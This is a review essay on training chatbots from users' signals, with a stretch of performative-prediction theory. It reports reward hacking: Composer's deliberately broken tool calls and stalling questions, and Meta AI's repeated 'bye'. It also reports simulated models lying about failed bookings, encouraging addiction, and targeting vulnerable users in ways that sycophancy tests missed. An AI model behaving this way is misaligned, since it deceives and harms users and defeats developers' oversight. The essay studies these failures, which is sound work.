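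*SalesLoop* (2026) covers a longer period. Its system ranks potential customers for sales staff and learns from the results of their work. Over 160 days, staff who used it made 4.7% more sales than the control group in one Chinese province and 8.7% more in another, or roughly two extra sales each. The smaller gain barely reached statistical significance. Because the sale of an expensive product is an outcome rather than an expression of approval, the study is good evidence for learning from results but weaker evidence for learning from reactions such as thumbs and hearts.

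The fullest record for chatbots comes from Meta. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes fifteen versions of a model that plays characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta released eight of them to the public between August 2024 and April 2025, each with a week-long A/B test, and seven of the eight increased engagement. The largest gains were 8.8% in how regularly people used the characters and 19.4% in how much they used them. The model also got better at staying in character, with violations of its instructions falling from 26.6% to 5.8%.

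These results are stronger evidence for training on real users' requests than for training on users' reactions, because most of the reward came from trained raters. Meta took conversations from live traffic and paid people to compare possible answers to them. Nie and colleagues judged users' own reactions too noisy to be the main reward. They used only two, a thumbs-up and whether the user continued the conversation within ten minutes, and used them to select training examples.

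Other companies are starting to sell such loops as a service. Trajectory's early customers include Harvey, which makes software for lawyers, and Decagon, which makes customer-service agents. MediaPost reports that Trajectory retrains models weekly and hopes to do so hourly or after every interaction. In the talk published by AI Engineer, Malde more cautiously calls the current practice "pseudo-continual learning", because data arrives continuously but the model still changes in batches.

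### Learning from what users write

Malde compares a bare reward to an essay marked 87 out of 100 with no comments. Jin and colleagues tried to learn from the comments users make in conversation. They tested their method, Reinforcement Learning from Human Interaction, on WildChat, the collection of ChatGPT conversations described earlier. By their count, 26.5% of users' messages in WildChat corrected or refined an earlier request, while 1.25% expressed praise.

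In their first method, the model receives its unsatisfactory answer and the user's follow-up, then rewrites the answer. If the user has asked for numbers and statistics, the rewrite adds them. The rewrite and the original then form a preference pair for DPO. A language model also summarises each user's past conversations in a short description, or *persona*, such as "prefers step-by-step reasoning in maths but quick answers in daily life". During training, the prompt includes this persona so that the model learns to fit its answers to the user's general preferences.

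The second method is for requests that drew no useful follow-up. The model writes 64 answers, a reward model scores them given the persona, and the highest- and lowest-scoring answers become a pair.

Each method has a baseline that leaves out what the user contributed. In the first method's baseline, the model writes a new answer without seeing the old one or the feedback. In the second's, the reward model scores answers without the persona. All versions started from Llama 3.1 8B, a small Meta model. OpenAI's o3 model then compared their answers with ChatGPT's original ones in conversations from 100 users, judging which answer each user would prefer. AlpacaEval 2 is a standard test of following instructions that uses no user history.

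| Training | Preferred to ChatGPT's answer | AlpacaEval 2, corrected for length |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.5% | 20.9% |
| New answers, no feedback | 46.3% | 34.7% |
| Rewrites guided by feedback | 52.0% | 35.2% |
| Reward model without persona | 47.9% | 77.0% |
| Reward model with persona | 51.3% | 77.9% |

Most of the improvement came without feedback from users. Guided rewrites raised the first score by 19.5 points, but new answers written without feedback raised it by 13.8, which leaves 5.7 points for the users' corrections. On AlpacaEval 2, the corrections added only half a point. Similarly, the personas added 3.4 points on users' own conversations and 0.9 on the general test. In these experiments, users' signals mostly helped the model learn what particular people wanted, which a generic reward could not have supplied.

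Ten human judges preferred both methods to the untrained Llama in more than 70% of comparisons. The judges did not compare the methods with the baselines, so their preferences don't isolate what users contributed either.

Two further experiments suggest that the first method depends on filtering the data and drawing it from many users. Without a filter to remove bad prompts and rewrites, the method gained only 2.5 points on users' conversations instead of about 23. Data from 1,268 users worked better than the same amount from ten heavy users. In a separate test, the average score on four reasoning benchmarks rose from 26.5% to 31.8%, but the "users" were simulated and only pointed to the step where a solution went wrong.

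The training data were fixed logs, and no user reacted to the retrained models. To avoid training on ChatGPT's writing, Jin and colleagues replaced its answers in the logs with Llama's, so a user's complaint could follow an answer that the user had never read. They expect a live loop to bring major further gains but have not run one.

### Is every reward hack a bug report?

Training on users' signals can also lead to reward hacking, in which a model scores well on the training signal in ways its designers did not want. Jackson and colleagues say the risk is greater in a live loop, because every stage from logging to scoring may have a gap that training can exploit. They found two such hacks in Composer.

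The first involved tool calls, the commands Composer uses to read files or run programs. Cursor's system used to discard any example with an invalid call, so Composer didn't get the usual negative reward if it failed the task. Composer learned to make broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by keeping those examples and counting them as failures.

The second was harder to spot because it resembled good behaviour. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, so code it didn't write couldn't lower its score. It learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions. Some questions are useful, but the reward never made asking another question worse than making an edit, and the share of responses containing edits began to fall steeply. Cursor noticed the fall while monitoring Composer and changed the reward.

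Jackson and colleagues nevertheless think that cheating is harder to get away with in a live loop. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score. Real users have work to finish and won't tolerate cheating, so each attempted hack "essentially becomes a bug report" that helps developers improve training. They say this holds only if the reward truly captures what users want.

Their own example doesn't quite fit the claim. By their account, they discovered the surplus of questions by monitoring how often Composer made edits, not through complaints from users. Developers can do the same monitoring in a simulation. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* describes how the team monitored simulated training, found the model writing long trains of thought into code comments and using the terminal for everything, and then added rewards to correct such habits.

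Real users can provide a measure that the reward doesn't control, and in one case this worked as the argument predicts. The twelfth version of Meta's character model did unusually well on its reward model's scores, beating the previous version on 70.7% of users' prompts. But when it went live, people who talked to the characters did so 2.9% less. Nie and colleagues concluded that training had led the model to produce responses that the reward model couldn't score reliably. There had been a warning before release, since the reward model scored the new version higher only 43.7% of the time on conversations from internal testing.

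The argument fails when users like the hack. Han and colleagues trained Meta AI on a mixture of rewards for helpfulness, safety and predicted hearts from users, and compared two weights for the hearts in a live A/B test. With the larger weight, users gave 28% more hearts. But the share of responses containing "bye" also rose, from 0.72% to 2.8%, and in some conversations the chatbot said it turn after turn to a user who hadn't finished. People often leave a heart as they end a conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one.

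That comes to about 280 more hearts and 21,000 more responses containing "bye" per million responses. Judged by the users' signal alone, the change was a success. The researchers found the fault because they read the conversations and counted the word, and because a separate model trained on raters' judgements scored the answers 16% lower for helpfulness.

With the smaller weight, hearts rose by 9.7% and the helpfulness score fell by 4%. Han and colleagues consider this a healthy balance and report no visible reward hacking in that version. Even so, 2.0% of its responses contained "bye", nearly three times the original rate, and it asked about half as many follow-up questions as before.

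## The case that such retraining rewards approval instead of quality

Meta's chatbot learned to say "bye" because users tend to send hearts when they leave. That fault was fairly harmless and easy to count. Williams and colleagues worry about harmful faults that users like and nobody thinks to count.

Training on users' reactions makes a model more likely to repeat whatever earned a good reaction. A correct and useful answer can earn a thumbs-up, but so can flattery, a cheerful message that hides a failure, or advice that steers the user towards a choice they will enjoy only briefly. The log records the same thumbs-up in each case, so training strengthens all of these behaviours.

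Small changes can add up over repeated rounds of retraining. A model with safety training will almost never tell a user to steal something, so users have almost no chance to reward it for that. But some of its refusals are gentler than others. If users who want encouragement prefer the gentlest ones, the next version is gentler on average, and its most indulgent answers go a little further than before. Users can then give those answers a thumbs-up in the next round.

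Retraining can favor approval over quality only if some people reward bad answers and the model learns in training what they reward. Researchers have tested these two conditions separately.

### Whether people reward agreement

The early evidence comes from paid raters. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) showed that five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta were all sycophantic. One of them, Claude 1.3, wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions when a user challenged its correct answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?"

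To see whether human ratings could be a cause, the team took 15,000 pairs of answers from an Anthropic data set in which crowdworkers had chosen the more helpful of two. GPT-4 compared the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness, empathy and agreement with the user's beliefs. The team then fitted a formula to the crowdworkers' choices:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(Σ αᵢφᵢ),

where φᵢ is 1 if answer A shows feature i more strongly, −1 if B does and 0 if neither does, and αᵢ is the weight that raters appear to give the feature. The formula predicted 71.3% of choices it had not seen, about as many as a preference model with 52 billion parameters trained on the same data.

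Agreement with the user was consistently one of the best predictors of a rater's choice, though not always the best. The effect was modest, since no feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points. In otherwise even comparisons, the answer that agreed with the user would be chosen at most about 56 times in 100. Truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be chosen.

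In a second experiment, the team collected 266 common misconceptions and wrote prompts in which a user states one and asks for a comment. Crowdworkers without internet access then chose between an answer that explained the mistake and one that persuasively agreed with it. They usually chose the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognise. The preference model used to train Claude 2 had the same weakness. On the hardest misconceptions, it scored the agreeing answer higher 45% of the time. When the correction came without an explanation, it scored the agreeing answer higher 95% of the time across all the misconceptions.

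The agreeing answers were unusually persuasive because the team had picked each from 4,096 attempts. But the crowdworkers didn't hold the false beliefs themselves, and a user who does is probably easier to please by agreeing.

Training on such ratings may not always make a model more sycophantic. When Sharma and colleagues used Claude 2's preference model to pick the best of up to 32 answers, two of their three measures of sycophancy fell. During Claude 2's reinforcement learning, two of the three rose. The model was already sycophantic when that stage began, so earlier training must have contributed too.

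Later work found that models can learn to mislead people as well as agree with them. Williams and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Jiaxin Wen and colleagues, in which training on human feedback led models to convince evaluators to approve wrong answers to factual and programming questions. The evaluators were real people, but again they were judging answers for a study, not using a product.

### A loop with simulated users

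Williams and colleagues ran a full feedback loop to test the other condition, whether training leads a model to produce what users reward. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small, safety-trained Meta model that behaved acceptably in almost all of their test conversations.

In each round, the latest version of the model talks to simulated users, and a second language model rates its answers from 1 to 10 from the user's point of view. The top-rated sixteenth of the conversations are treated as thumbs-up and the bottom-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down. The model trains on these once with KTO, which needs only a good or bad mark on each output, and the new version starts the next round. The researchers repeat this until the ratings stop rising.

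Out of every 160 conversations, ten receive a thumbs-up, ten receive a thumbs-down and 140 go unused. The researchers assigned thumbs this way because language models follow instructions badly when told to give feedback only occasionally. This method makes the signal tidier than a real log, because ten conversations get a thumbs-up even if they were barely better than the rest, whereas real users would probably not have rated them.

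The team built four settings, with about 128,000 different opening prompts written by Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

In the booking setting, a user asks for a flight, a hotel room, a restaurant table or a ticket. The booking tool always fails, and the user can't see the error. Simulated users gave low ratings when the assistant mentioned the error. After training, the assistant often told users that the booking had gone through. At other times it tried to talk them out of the trip, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. It also sometimes asked for more details, as if it hadn't yet tried to book.

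In the therapy setting, users described a problem such as gambling, smoking, theft or violence and wanted to give in to it, and the trained assistant encouraged them. One simulated user, a pharmacist addicted to the lottery, was thinking of selling the pharmacy's medicine to buy more tickets. The assistant called the plan clever, described it as borrowing and offered advice on not getting caught.

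Users in the advice setting are undecided about doing something harmful for the first time, such as smoking. A language model estimates from the conversation whether the user goes ahead. Users who go ahead have a good experience and tend to rate the rest of the conversation more highly. The assistant learned to leave out the drawbacks, and many more users went ahead. This is the clearest case of influence, because the assistant earned better ratings by changing what users did. It is also one of the least realistic, as Williams and colleagues acknowledge, since harmful choices don't reliably make users happier.

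The model's behavior changed least in the political setting, because it already tended to agree with users whose questions revealed their politics. After training, it agreed even with extreme views.

These behaviours appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme as training continued. They also appeared in Google's Gemma 2 models, the largest of which has 27 billion parameters. Before switching to KTO, the team used supervised training on the best-rated conversations, which produced similar results more slowly and less reliably. This suggests that the feedback causes the problem, rather than something specific to KTO. The habits could also spread to other settings, since a model trained only to give advice also lied about bookings.

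The paper doesn't specify whether training changed all of the model's weights or only an adapter, so it can't show whether an adapter would have limited the damage. Williams and colleagues expect a separate adapter for each user to make the damage worse, because training would fit the model more closely to each person's reactions.

### When only 2% of users are vulnerable

In those experiments, every simulated user rewarded the bad behaviour. This is plausible for booking errors, because no user can see the failed call, but much less plausible for therapy, where many people would value being told a hard truth. The team therefore reran the therapy setting with two kinds of user.

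Each conversation began with notes about the user, like those a chatbot's memory feature might store. The notes described vulnerable users as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent. Vulnerable users gave high ratings to answers that encouraged the harmful behaviour, and the others to answers that discouraged it.

Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the model learned to encourage them while behaving properly with everyone else. To see why, suppose an answer scores 1 if it is the kind the user wants and 0 otherwise. A model that discourages everyone averages 0.98, and one that encourages only the vulnerable users averages 1. A company watching the overall average would see a gain of just 0.02, but in conversations with vulnerable users the average rises from 0 to 1, which gives training a strong signal.

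The model can only do this if it can tell the groups apart, which it did well. In one follow-up experiment, the notes differed only in the user's favourite colour, which was red for vulnerable users and blue for the others. The model learned to target users who liked red, faster than when the notes described vulnerable users as gullible. In another experiment, there were no notes and the two groups' messages were hard to tell apart. The model struggled to distinguish the groups after a single message but had no trouble after two exchanges.

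When both groups opened with identical messages, the model made many mistakes. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with vulnerable users and 20% of those with the others. Under the simple scoring above, encouragement raises the average score only if the user is more likely than not to be vulnerable. Half of the users in these follow-up experiments were vulnerable, so a faint clue would be enough. If only 2% are vulnerable, the clue has to be more than 49 times as common among them as among other users. Being rare therefore protects vulnerable users as long as the model knows little about them, but a memory feature removes much of that protection.

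Such narrow targeting is hard to detect. The model trained with 2% vulnerable users scored about the same as the original on two sycophancy tests devised by Sharma and colleagues and on a test for toxic language. This makes sense because the questions in standard tests don't include notes saying that the user is gullible. The remedies that Williams and colleagues tried only partly worked.

The team also asked a model trained with 10% vulnerable users to write out private reasoning before it answered. One simulated user had stopped taking methamphetamine three days earlier and feared losing their job because of exhaustion. If the notes described the user as too dependent on the chatbot, the model recommended a small dose of the drug. If they described someone open to other ways of handling stress, it suggested exercise or meditation. In its reasoning, the model almost always presented the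 harmful advice as for the user's own good, although training had never involved written reasoning. Williams and colleagues caution that such text may not reflect how the model arrives at its answers.

### How much the simulation can show

No real person rated any of these answers, and the researchers wrote the simulated users' weaknesses into the instructions. In the overspending scenario, the model playing a vulnerable user was told that this user wanted the chatbot to affirm the decision to overspend. In the booking setting, the instructions for rating answers stated that the user doesn't like errors, and the assistant was told that users wouldn't learn of an error unless it told them. The experiments therefore can't show how often real users reward such behaviour.

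Williams and colleagues reply that they set out to show that manipulation can emerge in plausible settings, not to measure how common it is. They think at least a small minority of real users would give this kind of feedback. Some people like having their views confirmed, many rate an answer before its consequences appear, and nobody sees everything an assistant does. A few may reward harmful answers on purpose. If 2% of users giving such feedback is enough for manipulation to emerge, it matters less whether the average simulated user is realistic. Repeatedly deploying such models to real people would also have been expensive and, in these settings, ethically doubtful.

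They add that Wen and colleagues' results with real evaluators probably understate the danger of training on users' signals. A model usually knows nothing about the paid rater who will judge its answer, so it can only learn tricks that work on raters in general. Because it may know a great deal about a user, it could also learn tricks suited to that user.

This reply is convincing about what can happen, but it doesn't address how faint the signal might be in practice. The simulated ratings were detailed, consistent and available for every conversation, whereas BlenderBot's users rated only about 7% of its messages. If vulnerable users make up 2% of all users and rate answers equally seldom, they rate about 14 of every 10,000 answers, and some of those ratings will be for good answers. A small company might never collect enough of these ratings to teach a model anything, but a very large one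 could. In April 2025, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* put ChatGPT's audience at 500 million people a week, and 2% of that is 10 million.

Williams and colleagues also note that the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do serious harm occurred on some of the few platforms publicly known to train on user feedback. They suggest that this training could have been responsible for one of these cases. But the platforms were companion apps, which may attract more vulnerable people, so the pattern is weak evidence that the training caused the harm.

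### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Six months after Williams and colleagues first released their paper, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, days after finishing its release on 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April the company had decided this behaviour was unacceptable. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring an earlier version, which took about a day.

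OpenAI trains its models on several rewards at once, for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answer. The April update added a reward based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down. It also changed the use of memory and fresher data, among other things. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone. OpenAI's "early assessment" was that together they may have made the model sycophantic by weakening the influence of the main reward, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

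A made-up example shows how adding a reward can do this. Suppose the main reward scores an honest answer one point above a flattering one, and the thumbs reward scores the flattering answer two points above the honest one. If the weights are 0.8 for the main reward and 0.2 for thumbs, the honest answer leads by 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4 points. If they are 0.6 and 0.4, the flattering answer leads by 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 points, even though the main reward still scores the honest answer one point higher. OpenAI hasn't given the actual weights in its account.

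The thumbs data is therefore one of several suspected causes. OpenAI wrote that user feedback can sometimes favour agreeable answers and "likely" amplified the shift. It also reported that memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence of a general effect.

Before release, the model did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, but none of the evaluations used to decide on release measured sycophancy. In A/B tests, the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. The main warning came from expert testers, some of whom felt its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

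### What the A/B tests had selected

Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) give a fuller account of those tests in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for the *New York Times*. OpenAI had built many candidate versions and tried a handful on users. Four employees said that users preferred the answers from one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to ChatGPT every day when using it.

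The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that HH tried too hard to keep conversations going and praised users extravagantly. Three employees said the team set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy. Their account seems to conflict with OpenAI's statement that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy. The company released HH, and many of its most vocal users disliked it at once. One of them jokingly asked whether a café serving soggy cereal was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential".

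Users' approval was thus part of the reward during training and also influenced which candidate to release. Taking thumbs data out of the reward would not remove that second influence. A company that repeatedly picks whichever version brings people back most often, and builds the next one from it, is still running a slower feedback loop.

Returning to a chatbot may also be a poor sign that it is helping someone. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology followed 981 people who used ChatGPT daily for a month. Those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. People who were already lonely or unwell may have used it more, so this doesn't show that ChatGPT caused the harm, but it does show that heavy use isn't proof of benefit.

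The complaints about HH give some support to the developers' argument that real users expose faults, because users recognised within days what OpenAI's evaluations had missed. But they did so by complaining publicly, and the reactions OpenAI had measured before release were favourable.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries are more certain about the cause than OpenAI is. They write that the teams investigating HH found that training had caused the problem by giving too much weight to conversations users liked. Neither account describes an otherwise identical version trained without the thumbs reward, which would show whether that reward was the cause.

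The reward may not have been the only cause. The version OpenAI restored, known as GG, dated from March. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the last couple of updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries count GG among them. If the thumbs reward was new in April, something else must have made GG sycophantic.

It is less clear how new this use of thumbs data was. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) was surprised that this appeared to be the first time OpenAI had used the data this way, after collecting it for years. Yet in its first statement, quoted in a forum post also titled *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI described thumbs as one of the ways it teaches its models, and blamed the April update on too much attention to "short-term feedback". OpenAI may have used the same data before in a different or weaker form.

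GG remained the default for months. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, including nine who went to hospital and three who died. These cases show that a chatbot's constant agreement can accompany serious harm, but they don't show that training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings caused it.

In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as the default model. GPT-5 validated users less and pushed back against delusions. Psychiatrists at Stanford University and the organisation Common Sense Media compared the two and found GPT-5 better at detecting mental health problems. Some users found it cold. In October the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, told employees that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo with a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

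Users protested again when OpenAI announced it would retire GPT-4o on 13 February 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that 0.1% of ChatGPT's users, or perhaps 100,000 people, still chose it every day. Some of them may have known what suited them, and a warm manner isn't a fault in itself. But a thumbs-up looks the same whether the model's warmth helps the user or its flattery harms them.

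## The case that a loop with outside data settles

In Williams and colleagues' simulation, harmful behaviour became more extreme as training went on. Some other feedback loops settle, meaning that retraining on the latest data produces almost the same model again. The theory of when this happens is called performative prediction. It began with models such as credit scores, and some of its results now extend to language models.

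### When the model has little influence

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a bank that predicts whether applicants will repay their loans. If the model rates someone as risky, the bank charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. When the bank retrains the model, the data include defaults that the model helped to cause.

A model is performatively stable if retraining on the data it produces returns the same model. A simple example is a coin whose bias depends on the forecast. Suppose it lands heads 70% of the time when the forecast is 50%, and each percentage point added to the forecast raises the chance of heads by 0.2 percentage points. A model trained on those results forecasts 70%, which raises the true rate to 74%. The next model forecasts 74%, which raises the true rate to 74.8%. With further retraining, the forecasts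 settle at 75%, where the forecast matches the true rate.

A forecast of about 83% would have a lower average squared error than the stable forecast. The coin would then land heads only about 77% of the time, but a more lopsided coin is easier to predict. Retraining doesn't find this better forecast because each round fits the latest data without accounting for how the new forecast will change the coin.

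Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining settles on a stable model if ε × β/γ is below 1. Here ε measures how far the data move when the model changes, β how strongly the training gradient responds to a change in the data, and γ how sharply the loss curves around its minimum. Each round multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most this product, so a value of 0.5 removes at least 99.9% of the distance in ten rounds. If the product is not below 1, retraining may never settle. For example, if the outcome is always 0 when the model predicts at least one half and 1 when it predicts less, the predictions alternate between 0 and 1 forever.

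Real systems often have jumps of this kind. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, call the assumption of weak, smooth influence "patently false in practice". If a doctor treats every patient above a fixed risk score, a patient's prospects change abruptly when their score crosses it. Tab's 25% threshold works similarly, since a tiny change in the model can decide whether a programmer sees a suggestion.

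Stronger influence also makes stable models hard to find. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) showed that just above Perdomo and colleagues' limit, finding a stable model is in general as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium of a game, a problem with no known efficient general method.

Farina and Perdomo avoid the problem by choosing at random among several models. If the loss is convex (bowl-shaped), a stable mixture of models always exists, however strongly the models influence the data. But the number of deployments their method needs grows with the number of parameters. An adapter for a single 4096-by-4096 matrix has 65,536 parameters, so even one deployment per parameter would take 37 years at Cursor's pace of one round every five hours. The guarantee also doesn't cover neural networks, because their losses aren't convex.

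### When the model has a lot of influence

Hardt doesn't limit the model's influence and assumes instead that part of the outcome is independent of the model. Take a site that predicts how long people will watch each video and gives the videos with the highest predictions the best places on the page. The average watch time in round t is

αf* + βf(t),

where f* is the stable part, such as the video's quality, and f(t) is the site's prediction. The numbers α and β set the strength of the stable part and of the feedback. (This β has nothing to do with the β in the KL penalty or DPO.)

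The next model minimises the average of (f − Y)² + δf², where Y is the watch time and δ sets a penalty on large predictions. If m is the average watch time, the derivative is 2(f − m) + 2δf. Setting this to zero gives f = m/(1 + δ), and so

f(t+1) = (αf* + βf(t)) / (1 + δ).

Let α = 1 and β = 1.5, so that the site's prediction counts for more than quality. For a video of quality 1 and a first prediction of 0, retraining without a penalty gives 1, 2.5, 4.75, 8.1 and so on without limit. With a penalty of δ = 1, it gives 0.5, 0.88, 1.16, 1.37, approaching 2. In general, the limit is αf*/(1 + δ − β), here 2f*, and each round multiplies the distance to it by β/(1 + δ), here three quarters. With positive feedback, the loop settles whenever δ is greater than β − 1.

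A prediction of 2f* is a wrong estimate of quality, but it ranks the videos correctly because it doubles every score. Suppose a good video has quality 1 and a poor one 0.5, but the first model scores them 0 and 4. After six rounds with the penalty, the scores are about 1.64 and 1.53, and the good video stays ahead. After six rounds without the penalty, the scores are about 21 and 56, and the poor video's lead keeps growing.

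Without a penalty, the loop has a stable point, −2f*, but that point ranks the videos backwards, and retraining moves away from it. The penalty therefore changes the problem instead of helping retraining reach an existing solution. Anagnostides and colleagues warn that such penalties can remove the meaningful stable points, but losing the backwards ranking in this example does no harm.

A developer needs β to choose δ, and Hardt shows how to calculate β from three successive models. With δ = 1, the first two changes in the example are 0.5 and 0.375. Dividing the second by the first gives 0.75, and multiplying that by 1 + δ gives β = 1.5. This works only if quality and feedback stay constant between rounds.

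In Hardt's summary example, a click depends 90% on where the site displays an item and 10% on the item's quality. Repeated retraining still leads to ranking by quality, but the error shrinks by only a tenth each round, so removing 90% of it takes 22 rounds. Those rounds would take less than five days at Cursor's pace, or almost two years for a company that retrains monthly.

### The parallel for generated text

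In the video example, the outside information comes from viewers' reactions. Developers can also supply it as reference data, which is training data from outside the loop. Research on models that learn from generated text shows what happens with and without this data.

In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small Meta model, on Wikipedia articles. The model then generated a continuation for every block of the training text, and these continuations became the next model's entire training set. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the original model continued with text about architecture. The fifth-round model listed languages, and the ninth-round model listed jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

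In model collapse, rare content disappears first, and the output eventually bears little resemblance to the original data. The main cause is chance. If a word makes up one in a thousand words and a model generates a thousand words, the word is missing from the sample about 37% of the time. A model trained only on a sample without the word can't bring it back. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, a 2024 paper, found that in a simple model the time before a word disappears grows roughly in proportion to its frequency in the original text.

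Keeping some original data helps a great deal. When Shumailov and colleagues mixed a random 10% of the original text into each round, performance fell only slightly. Bertrand, Bose and colleagues (2023), in *On the Stability of Iterative Retraining of Generative Models*, proved that a loop is stable if the first model is good enough and each round includes enough real data. For a type of model that can fit the data perfectly, "enough" means more than two real examples for every generated one. Their image generators stayed stable with that much real data on photographs of faces, and one also stayed stable with equal numbers of real and generated images on a simpler dataset. Each round reused the same real images, so the loop didn't need new ones.

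Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, tested whether keeping old data prevents the decline seen when new data replaces it. They trained small language models on children's stories, generated an equally large set of new stories each round, and trained a new model from scratch on either the new stories alone or all the stories so far. Error rose each round when the new stories replaced the old ones, and by the eighth round a model was writing about "Grandma's possibilitant". Error stayed level or fell when the stories accumulated. The amount of data didn't explain the difference, because models trained only on generated stories still got worse, though more slowly, when their training sets were as large as the accumulated ones. The original stories came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so outside data doesn't have to be written by humans to keep the loop stable.

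For a simple regression model, Gerstgrasser and colleagues could calculate the error exactly. With replacement, the error after n rounds is n times the first model's. With accumulation, it is

1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²

times the first model's, which never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. After ten rounds the two figures are 10 and 1.55. Round i's data make up only 1/i of the pool, so their noise adds only 1/i² to the squared error.

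Accumulating data doesn't fully solve the problem. The team's image generators still got slowly worse and stopped drawing details such as glasses. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) proves that some models collapse even when data accumulate, and *Strong Model Collapse* (2024) finds that collapse persists unless the generated share of the data shrinks to zero. The 2024 finding is compatible with Gerstgrasser and colleagues' result because the two papers use "collapse" differently. Gerstgrasser and colleagues mean error that grows without limit, while *Strong Model Collapse* compares training on a mixture with training on the same amount of real data. An error that levels off at 1.64 times its starting value isn't collapse in the first sense but may be in the second.

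Hardt explains the stability with the same reasoning as for videos. Let λ be the share of generated text in each round's data. With unlimited data, a model matches its training text exactly, so its probabilities are 1 − λ times those of real text plus λ times those of the previous model. Each round therefore multiplies the gap between the model and real text by λ. If 90% of the text is generated, the gap still shrinks by a tenth of its remaining size each round.

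This explains why real data stabilises the loop, but not why collapse happens without it. If λ is 1, the formula gives the same model in every generation, because it assumes unlimited data and so leaves out the sampling errors that cause collapse.

The formula also shows that keeping all the old data, which protects against forgetting, slows the correction of early mistakes. If each round adds one part real text to nine parts generated, a model trained only on the latest mixture halves its original error in seven rounds. A model trained on the whole pool takes more than a thousand rounds, because the earlier generated text stays in the pool.

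### What a settled loop has learned

A chatbot's users may consistently reward something other than quality. If so, Hardt's stable part contains whatever they reward, and the loop converges to it.

Flattery is a plausible candidate. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people had short conversations with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging assistant, and 54.6% chose the sycophantic one as the assistant they would most like to keep talking to. Those who chose it were more likely than the others to say that their choice understood them best, but no more likely to say that it gave the most useful advice. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that people rated sycophantic answers about 9% higher in quality.

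People's taste for flattery has limits. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), people were more satisfied with an ordinary assistant than with a deliberately objective one, but the ordinary one also scored higher than two versions designed to be sycophantic. None of these results shows that a liking for flattery lasts through months of use. If it does, a penalty won't remove it. Suppose the stable part of users' reactions is 1 for an honest answer and 1.2 for a flattering one. With α = 1, β = 1.5 and δ = 1 as before, the scores settle at 2 and 2.4, so the flattering answer still scores higher.

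The fading of the first model's influence then becomes a problem. It reduces the first model's errors, which Hardt considers an advantage, but it also reduces any honesty that developers trained into the model, at the same rate. Even if the first model scored honesty at 4 and flattery at 0, flattery would be ahead after nine rounds.

A different penalty could prevent this. Hardt's penalty pulls scores towards zero. If it pulled them towards the original model's scores g, the limit would be (αf* + δg)/(1 + δ − β), and the original model would have a permanent influence. In the example, honesty would settle at 10 and flattery at 2.4. A KL penalty measured from the original model works similarly, though it also preserves that model's faults. As in the treaty example, pulling the scores towards the previous round's model would only slow the growth, here from 50% a round to 25%.

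Feedback can also be stronger for some outputs than for others. Hardt shows that each output then settles at its own limit, s/(1 + δ − β), where s is the stable part of the reaction to it. Suppose users value honest answers at 1 and flattering ones at 0.8, but flattery reinforces itself more, perhaps because praise leads people to expect more praise. If β is 0.5 for honesty and 1.2 for flattery, then with δ = 1 honesty settles at 0.67 and flattery at 1, which reverses the users' initial ranking. In this case, a δ above 3 would restore the right order. But a penalty that strong shrinks every score, so with limited data, noise could hide the differences between outputs.

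Users' tastes may also change. *Partially Performative Prediction* (Lee and Zrnic, 2026) studies populations that change both because of the model and for unrelated reasons. Hardt's analysis allows for this too, but the loop may then keep tracking the changing population without ever settling. If using a chatbot gives people a lasting taste for flattery, as exposure shifted interests in Jiang and colleagues' simulation, then the model has helped shape the part of their reactions that was supposed to be independent of it.

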